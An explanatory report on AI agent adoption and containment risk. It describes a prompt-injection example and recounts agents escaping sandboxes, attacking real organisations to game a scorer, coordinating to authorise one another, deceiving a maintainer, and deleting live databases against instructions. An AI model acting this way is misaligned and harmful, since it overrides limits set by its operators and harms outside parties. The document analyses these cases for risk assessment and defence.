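# Whether security incidents should slow the adoption of AI agents, and how organisations weigh speed against containment risk

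## AI agents in companies and what slowing adoption could mean

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out through tools such as databases, email or code. By the mid-2020s, companies were using agents for software development, customer service and back-office administration. In 2025 and 2026, some agents exceeded the limits their operators had set, both in laboratory tests and in companies. In the best-known case, described in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. These incidents raised the question of whether organisations should slow their adoption of agents, and what exactly they would be slowing. Much depends on what an agent can access and what it can do there.

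### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent starts when an invoice arrives by email. It opens the attachment, picks out the supplier, amount and order number, finds the order in the purchasing system, and compares quantities and prices. If they match, it submits the payment in the finance software. If the order number is missing, it can search the mailbox for the order or write to the supplier and ask. The language model generates that step from its general instructions and what the agent has found so far, without anyone having written a rule for missing order numbers.

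*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says the main difference between generative and agentic AI is that generative AI produces text or images for a person to use, while agentic AI connects the model to other software and takes actions through it. A clerk who uses a chatbot to read an invoice makes the payment herself, so a misreading does no harm until she acts on it. An agent that misreads the invoice will make a wrong payment unless something else stops it.

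Ordinary automation also pays invoices without a clerk, and firms have used it for decades. A conventional program might pay whenever the order number, supplier and amount match, and send everything else to a person. It always treats the same invoice the same way, and an auditor can read the rule. In *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026), Vineet Moroney of the software firm Xoriant distinguished such deterministic processes, where an input yields one output, from probabilistic ones, where it can yield several. He said language models raise both the error rate and a company's ability to tailor the process. Many products mix the two, for instance a fixed payment routine in which a model only reads the document, so the difference between automation and agents is a matter of degree.

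The invoice agent usually involves two organisations. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer, here the manufacturer, uses the agent in its own work and decides which company systems it may access.

### Keeping the agent within bounds

Containment means technical limits on which systems, data and networks an agent can reach and what it can do there. Sensible limits would let the invoice agent read the accounts mailbox, look up orders and pay suppliers already on the register, up to a fixed sum, but keep it out of payroll, personnel files and the open internet. Before the agent handles real money, the manufacturer can test it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox could be a copy of the finance software with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank.

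Many of these limits work through credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove its identity to other systems. An agent can use anything its credentials give access to, and so can a thief who copies them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly.

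Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it, limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The invoice agent has to read orders, so it gets permission to read them but not to alter them. This is less convenient, since every unforeseen case needs a person or a new permission. The six agencies describe an imaginary firm that gave a similar agent, used for procurement, broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviewed its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromised a minor tool connected to the agent, inherited the agent's access, and could then change contracts and approve payments. No alert went off, and the logs looked legitimate because the entries carried the identity of a trusted agent.

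An attacker may be able to misdirect an AI agent without breaking into anything, by planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice with a line in tiny white type saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. A clerk would not see the line, but a language model takes in the firm's instructions and the invoice as one run of text, and developers have no fully dependable way to keep it from acting on the invoice's words.

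Least privilege helps against this up to a point. An agent without permission to change bank details cannot redirect the payment, but it could still overpay a dishonest supplier on the register if the planted text led it to skip the comparison with the order. That overpayment would be an agent incident, which means any harmful or unauthorised event caused by or through an agent. It would not be a containment failure, in which an agent reaches a system or takes an action outside the limits set for it, because the payment would cross no technical limit. The Hugging Face break-in was a containment failure, and the stronger containment that might have prevented it would not prevent the overpayment.

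If the limits fail, the manufacturer can use a kill switch, which stops an agent at once by cutting off its model, credentials or network access. It can also attempt a rollback, which restores data and systems to their state before the agent acted. A rollback can repair an altered supplier record but cannot recover money that has left the bank.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. An agent that matches invoices to orders could probably meet that standard if a clerk makes the payments, but letting the agent pay on its own would be hard to reconcile with the advice.

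### How far companies have gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey on whether organisations were scaling AI agents, the step after experimenting and piloting. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent in 2025. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

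Even so, use was fairly narrow. About two in ten respondents reported scaling agents across the whole organisation, compared with 47 per cent for chatbots. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, based on the same survey, reports that 12 per cent were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

Another survey seems at first to contradict the 40 per cent figure. *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports a survey of 505 decision makers at Global 2000 companies, which the analyst firm HFS Research conducted with the IT company Infosys. Only 16 per cent reported enterprise-wide scope, and 60 per cent said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks.

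Much of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions. If the manufacturer runs its invoice agent at full volume, but only in the finance department, it counts towards McKinsey's 40 per cent but not the 16 per cent. Daher and colleagues asked about the scope of a company's single most advanced agent, so a company with dozens of agents in separate departments could still answer "single department". Infosys's own summary describes the result as the share of organisations that "have deployed agentic AI at an enterprise level", a looser claim than the question supports.

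The 60 per cent figure also needs care, because it combines 29 per cent whose best agent executes one task, such as sending a reminder, with 31 per cent whose best agent handles multi-step logic, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. The "simple" category therefore includes everything the invoice agent does except the payment itself. McKinsey's definition requires a system that can plan and execute multiple steps in a workflow, so an agent that only sends reminders would not count. Respondents may not have applied any definition strictly, since only 54 per cent of those in the HFS survey agreed that teams in their organisation shared an understanding of what agentic AI is.

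The surveys also sampled different groups. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 nations and included people whose organisations used no agents. The adoption stages in the HFS survey start at piloting, so its sample appears to include only companies that had at least begun piloting. Narrower samples can produce far higher numbers. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports a poll of UK cyber-security leaders by the software company ServiceNow, in which 51 per cent of firms ran between 100 and 999 agents and 38 per cent ran 1,000 or more. All three surveys come from companies that sell advice or software for adopting AI, and none of them counted agents independently.

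The McKinsey figures are the best of these for showing the trend, because McKinsey asked a broad sample a similar question in successive years. But they cannot show any reaction to the Hugging Face incident, because the survey closed on 8 June 2026 and OpenAI disclosed the incident in July.

### Four things that slowing can mean

People who urge companies to slow down may have different measures in mind. The most drastic is to withdraw agents already in use. The manufacturer switches off the invoice agent and clerks go back to paying suppliers, provided enough of them still know the work. This removes the agent's risk along with any savings, and it works only on agents the company knows about. Staff may be using shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without their organisation's approval or knowledge, and 24 per cent of respondents in the ServiceNow poll had found unregistered agents running in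 live systems.

A company can instead freeze new rollouts. The invoice agent keeps running, while a planned agent for customer refunds waits. Freezing rollouts and withdrawing agents both count as a pause if the halt lasts until a stated condition is met. Without such a condition, it is unclear what would end the halt. Some companies have a permanent form of the freeze that applies to each agent separately. According to PTI's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026), 30 per cent of Indian organisations in another ServiceNow survey enforced an automated gate that blocks an agent until it passes security checks. Neither kind of freeze changes the permissions that existing agents hold.

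Delaying adoption of the most capable models is a narrower step. The manufacturer keeps its agent and plans further ones, but runs them on an older or weaker model. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the software company QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most enterprises should for now choose cheaper, less capable models, partly for security and partly because they lack a business reason for the strongest ones. This makes some sense as a precaution against containment failures, because the OpenAI models got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, as TechTarget notes, and a weaker model is less likely to find one. But it does little to fix the problem of an agent with too much access, and a weaker model may also misread more invoices.

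The last possibility is restricted deployment, in which agents stay in use but with less authority, fewer systems or more human approval. The invoice agent would still match invoices to orders and prepare the payments, but a clerk would release them. Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai described to Das and Aryan a graded scheme in which an agent can execute some actions directly, needs confirmation for others, and has no access to the rest. Some US banks have tightened controls on their agents along broadly these lines, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

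Survey figures also point to this kind of slowing. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) compares two rounds of a VentureBeat survey of companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 per cent said that they let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. Because the question combines current practice with plans, the fall could mean that companies took authority away from agents, or only that they dropped plans to grant it. The two rounds may also have had different respondents. Even if companies did give each agent less authority, they could still add more agents, and 60 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to raise AI investment over the following year.

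### Slowing adoption and slowing development

Deployers decide on each of these measures. A separate debate is about whether developers should slow their work on the most capable models, known as frontier models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, urged companies to slow frontier development and won support from other major developers. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

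Whether companies should slow their adoption of AI agents is a separate question from whether laboratories should pause AI development. If laboratories paused, the manufacturer's agent would still pay invoices with the same permissions, and the manufacturer could switch its agent off without affecting any laboratory's training schedule. The two debates overlap when a developer postpones a new model, because deployers then have longer to prepare before they must decide whether to use it.

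## What the containment failures of 2025 and 2026 showed

The most detailed accounts of agents acting outside their set limits come from AI laboratories and government testers, and most of these accounts concern cyber evaluations. In a cyber evaluation, staff ask an agent to break into a program or simulated network and bring back a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. They usually switch off the model's classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous activity, to see what the model can do without them. Agents have also caused damage during ordinary programming work.

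### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym on several of its models. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, was behind most of what followed. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permission to contact the other agents. But the agents could fetch software packages from a store that OpenAI hosted, and this store was connected to the internet. OpenAI ran the evaluation with the classifiers off and without the monitoring it used elsewhere to scan a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

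*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They also got into a test application that another company's customer had put online, and later into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

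OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, work on its premises to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

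The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. However, they inferred from a published paper on ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

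The transcripts also show how agents influenced one another. One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and held back. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left the board. A company whose agents can exchange messages could have the same problem without an outside attacker, because a message from one agent can influence another much as a prompt injection does.

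Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in, and the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. On 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network. Staff connected the two events the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

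Agents first gained unintended internet access through the package store on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the July alert. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and going online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

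OpenAI briefly stopped the evaluations after the agents' traffic crashed the package store on 4 July. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again by another route. The leaders of the response had not realised that the agents were coordinating, so they fixed the software flaws but kept what made those flaws dangerous, a shared service connected to the outside. A pause can therefore fail if it ends once the known faults are fixed.

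OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In tests after the incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The company also found that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both results itself after the incident, and it had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the safeguards work, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary.

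### The three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The evaluations used test environments built by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to get out, whereas Claude had none to defeat. It still counts as a containment failure because Anthropic had set a limit that nobody enforced.

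In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. None of this took unusual skill, because Claude got in through weak passwords, services that required no login and other well-known weaknesses.

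The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the breaches, which might have stayed unknown for much longer if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted the review. Anthropic could find them within two days because it had kept the transcripts, which matters to any company deciding what its own agents should log.

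Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend. That is largely fair, since Claude had false information about where it was. But in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that the target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that the internet it saw was staged. Only the internal model, the newest, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic finds that somewhat encouraging but cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend. A correct network setting would have prevented all three breaches, whatever the model concluded about its surroundings.

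### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs.

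In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI added that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this had depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

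The overall rate of 10 runs in 122 hides a large difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures need care because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

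AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers. It says no agent escaped the sandbox, so this was an agent incident rather than a containment failure. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated network, and their instructions listed several systems as out of scope. But OpenAI pointed out in its account of the tests that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. Some task instructions also contained errors that made the exercise look unsolvable by the intended route. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

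The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but nobody had been watching the runs themselves, so the agents had up to three days before staff stopped them.

AISI later used what it had learned to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a full simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that others will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of the exercise. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local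 systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. This suggests a problem for companies that rely on human approval, because a model may treat a vague or routine answer as a yes. AISI says the whole test is limited because a model may behave differently if it detects a simulation. The classifiers were also off in this test.

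### Agents doing ordinary work

The best-known workplace case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported publicly that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to change nothing. The ban was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to change the live data. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

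A similar thing happened in 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had run into a login problem during routine work, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database's storage in seconds. The token had far broader permissions than its original purpose required, and the hosting company kept the backups in the same storage, so the agent deleted those too. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers depended on the data, which the hosting company later restored.

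Each account comes from the customer who suffered the loss, and neither has had an outside investigation like the one by METR and Redwood, but the main facts are simple. In each case, an agent with the power to delete live data deleted it using a command that the system accepted as valid, so the agent did not have to find a software flaw.

A government case is harder to classify. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists the breach among incidents that occurred during testing, which would put it closer to the laboratory cases than to Replit or PocketOS. The portal's operator did not have to be using the agent to be breached by it, and neither did Hugging Face or the three organisations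 that Claude breached, so an organisation that pauses its own agents is still exposed to those run by others.

### Whether laboratory failures predict company failures

The test results may be less relevant to a company whose agent pays invoices, partly because the testers had removed safeguards that its agent would have. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a big difference if it holds up, and Anthropic likewise states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

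The reduction comes partly from the instructions and software that OpenAI adds to the model in its own products. A company that builds an agent directly on the model writes its own instructions and may leave out OpenAI's software. Even a rare failure will eventually occur in a company that runs a thousand agents every day, but nobody has published the failure rate for ordinary work needed to calculate how soon.

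The tasks are a second reason for doubt. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to break into software, and an agent that has spent hours attacking one program could easily move on to another, which is less of a concern when the task is matching invoices. The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the setting can matter. In AISI's attack simulation, it went out of bounds far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office environments. The second result comes from Astra's developer, and the two tests measured different things. But if both results are right, ranking models by their conduct in cyber evaluations could mislead a company choosing one for its accounts department.

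OpenAI traces the early history of the Hugging Face incident to tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, which somewhat weakens this objection. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from several linked documents, but it had no internet access and could not open them. After long reasoning, it tried and failed to get online by breaking through the package store. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing scientific data file left the first note for other agents. In another training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full administrative rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Training then rewarded such solutions, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

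These were research models in training, and no customer's agent is known to have done the same while working on a spreadsheet. But the pressure on them was ordinary. Their instructions asked for a result that the permitted tools could not produce, and they had no accepted way to give up. An invoice agent faces similar pressure whenever an order number is missing and the supplier does not answer. It has a safe way out if it can hand the invoice to a clerk and count the job as finished, but it may not have one if its instructions demand that every invoice be paid by Friday.

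Only some of the models involved were unreleased. The main one at OpenAI was a prototype, and some of its agents had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's products allow. But Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Agents running that model also reproduced one of the break-ins. Anthropic describes only one of the three models in its own cases as an internal research model. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

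Any company's IT staff would recognise many of the weaknesses. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the package store. Hugging Face users had left passwords in public view. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the test machines were online. The exception was the unknown software flaws in the OpenAI case, because exploiting them required a very capable model. The other faults are common and can harm a company even when no frontier model is involved.

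Later tests give another reason not to rely on the internal network to stop a misbehaving agent. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target part of the network in every completed run without human help, and the newer model's median successful run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents were following AISI's instructions, so the result shows their ability, not their inclination to go out of bounds. No security team was responding to the attacks, the safeguards were off, and a mistake in the range's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

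Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also pointed out that the simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones. The accidental router fault arguably makes the test more realistic, since real networks also have many accidental faults.

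Companies probably also watch their agents less closely than laboratories do, though none of these studies compares the two directly. OpenAI reports that it monitors the chain of thought in a significant majority of its own staff's use of coding agents, while companies with unregistered agents, such as some in the ServiceNow poll, cannot monitor those agents at all. Even the laboratories were slow. OpenAI's staff saw early signs and misjudged them, Anthropic learned of its incidents after about three months, and AISI caught its own through a general network alarm. An accounts department is unlikely to notice an incident sooner than these specialists, who took days or months even though they were running attack tests.

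The Replit and PocketOS cases are the strongest evidence for an ordinary company, because the agents came from commercial products and were doing the work people buy them for. The two deletions show that an agent can cause serious loss using only access it already has or can easily get, but two publicised cases cannot show how common such accidents are. Surveys of companies are a better, though imperfect, guide to that. The laboratory cases are a poor guide to how often a company's agent will misbehave, but they are more useful as evidence of which controls fail when an agent tries to get around them. Written instructions failed repeatedly, and so did a sandbox that shared a service with the outside world.

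### What would have prevented the harm

The table sorts the cases by their main cause. The answers about prevention are inferences from the published accounts, and a few are uncertain. "Pause" means that the organisation running the agent had halted it before the incident. A pause would prevent nearly every incident but would also stop all the agent's work, so that column is most informative where the answer is not "yes". "Narrower permission" covers tighter limits on networks and credentials as well as on data.

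Hugging Face appears twice in the table because it and OpenAI had different ways to prevent the incident. For Hugging Face this was an outside attack, even though no human attacker had planned it. No case involved a criminal taking over a company's own agent through prompt injection, so the table contains no evidence on that danger. Backups help only when data is lost or altered, so they would not have helped the organisations whose credentials or files an agent had copied.

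| Case | Main cause | Pause | Narrower permission | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Excess access; the agent also ignored an instruction to change nothing | Yes | Yes, if the agent could not alter live data | Yes; a rollback restored the data |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Excess access through a token with too much authority | Yes | Yes, if the token had covered only its original purpose | Yes, if stored separately from the live data |
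| Hugging Face break-in, as seen from OpenAI | Agent exceeding its task | Only a longer one; a halt of about two days did not | Probably, if the package store had had no route to the internet | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, as seen from Hugging Face | Outside attacker, in the form of another company's agents | No; its own agents played no part | Partly; tighter credentials could have limited the spread | No |
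| Three organisations breached by Claude, 2026 | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes, if the test machines had been offline as intended | No |
| AISI's 122 runs, 2026 | Agent exceeding its task, with open internet access | Yes, though AISI found no resulting harm | Yes, if agents could only download approved tools | No |
| Medicare statistics portal, 2026 | Probably agent exceeding its task | Yes, by OpenAI; no, by the portal's operator | Probably, if the agent could not reach outside systems | No |

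## How often agents cause incidents inside companies

In surveys, the share of companies reporting an AI agent incident ranges from 20 to 98 per cent. The low figure comes from *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) by the security company NeuralTrust, which asked 164 security and data leaders in August and September 2025, "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" Of these, 19.5 per cent said yes. The high figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which reports a survey, supported by the data-protection company Rubrik, in which 98 per cent of 804 executives said their organisation had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident.

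The second survey began in December 2025, about three months after the first ended. Agents can hardly have become five times as dangerous in that time, so most of the gap between the surveys must come from differences in their questions and respondents.

### What counts as an incident

According to a widely quoted figure from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing connections between programs, 88 per cent of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to AI agents in the past twelve months (CIO Dive, 2026). That figure could include firms that noticed odd traffic, investigated and found nothing. Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) omits the word "suspected" from its opening lines and refers to firms "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks".

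It is unclear which sample the 88 per cent figure comes from. Shadow AI Watch describes a survey of 919 participants and a separate one that the research firm Opinion Matters conducted in December 2025 with 750 technology executives in the United States and the United Kingdom. The figure is sometimes cited with the sample of 919, but an article on longform.social links the question to the 750 executives.

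Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence, and 65 per cent reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. According to TechInformed, 29 per cent of all respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36 per cent reported a near miss caught in time, so more than half of the 65 per cent had no material harm to report. Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly* treats the 29 per cent as a share of the 65, which would mean that only 19 per cent of all respondents had suffered an impact. That must be a misreading, because 29 and 36 add up to 65.

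The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) also reports a figure of 65 per cent, the share of 418 IT and security professionals who reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Here the figure covers incidents of any kind. The Paypers reports that among organisations with incidents, 61 per cent had data exposed and 43 per cent had operations disrupted, or about 40 and 28 per cent of all respondents. These shares are more useful than the headline figure to a company worried about harm, although "data exposure" could mean one misdirected file or a whole customer database.

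In the same month, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey, for the security company Zenity, in which only 47 per cent of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. Claw Times reports a sample of 445. The two surveys differ by 18 points, and if both samples were random, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven. The wording of the questions or the choice of respondents probably explains most of the difference. In the Zenity survey, 53 per cent had seen agents exceed their permissions, which is more than reported an incident, so some respondents apparently did not count exceeding permissions as an incident. EMA's 65 per cent is closer in meaning to this 53 per cent than to the 65 per cent in the other survey.

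Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building agents, has published its main figure, 79 per cent, with three different meanings. *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), a press release, gives it as the share of enterprises that had to reverse an action taken by an agent. *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), which presents the results from 408 IT and engineering leaders, gives it as the share of "consequential autonomous actions" that needed manual reversal. *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (Bhandari, 2026) gives it as the share of organisations whose agents had taken such actions at all, but puts that share at 82 per cent a few paragraphs earlier.

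The figure is most likely the share of companies that had reversed an agent's action, rather than the share of actions reversed, because managers answering a questionnaire could hardly count every action their agents had taken. If it covers only the 82 per cent of companies whose agents had taken a consequential action, then about 65 per cent of all the companies had reversed one. Kore.ai's consequential actions include payments, approvals and data migrations, which are ordinary work for an agent, so a reversal doesn't always mean there was an agent incident. For example, a clerk might cancel an agent's payment because the supplier sent the wrong invoice.

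In a ServiceNow survey of more than 3,700 security leaders worldwide, 90 per cent reported an "agentic AI security incident" in the past year. ITPro gives 88 per cent for the United Kingdom, and NDTV Profit's *92% Of Indian Companies Faced AI Agent Security Incident Last Year* gives 92 per cent for India, from 500 respondents. Respondents might have differed on whether a prompt injection blocked by a filter counts as an incident. Only 36 per cent of the affected businesses contained their incident within 24 hours, which could mean that the incidents were serious or that they were too minor to be urgent.

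| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders, August–September 2025 | A security incident related to agents, at any time | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, published April 2026 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
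| EMA, for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its scope or access, near misses included | 65% |
| *New Kore.ai Survey* | 408 US technology leaders, May 2026 | Having had to reverse an agent's action | 79% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives, December 2025 (some accounts give 919) | An incident experienced or suspected in the past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow, United Kingdom | Cyber-security leaders, published October 2026 | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
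| ServiceNow, worldwide | More than 3,700 security leaders, published October 2026 | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 90% |
| Economist Enterprise, for Rubrik | 804 executives, December 2025–January 2026 | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Together, the figures from Token Security, EMA, Kore.ai, Gravitee and ServiceNow's UK poll cover confirmed breaches, suspicions, near misses and cancelled transactions. Because they mix such different events, no company could use their average of 77 per cent to estimate its own risk.

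### Who answered and who paid

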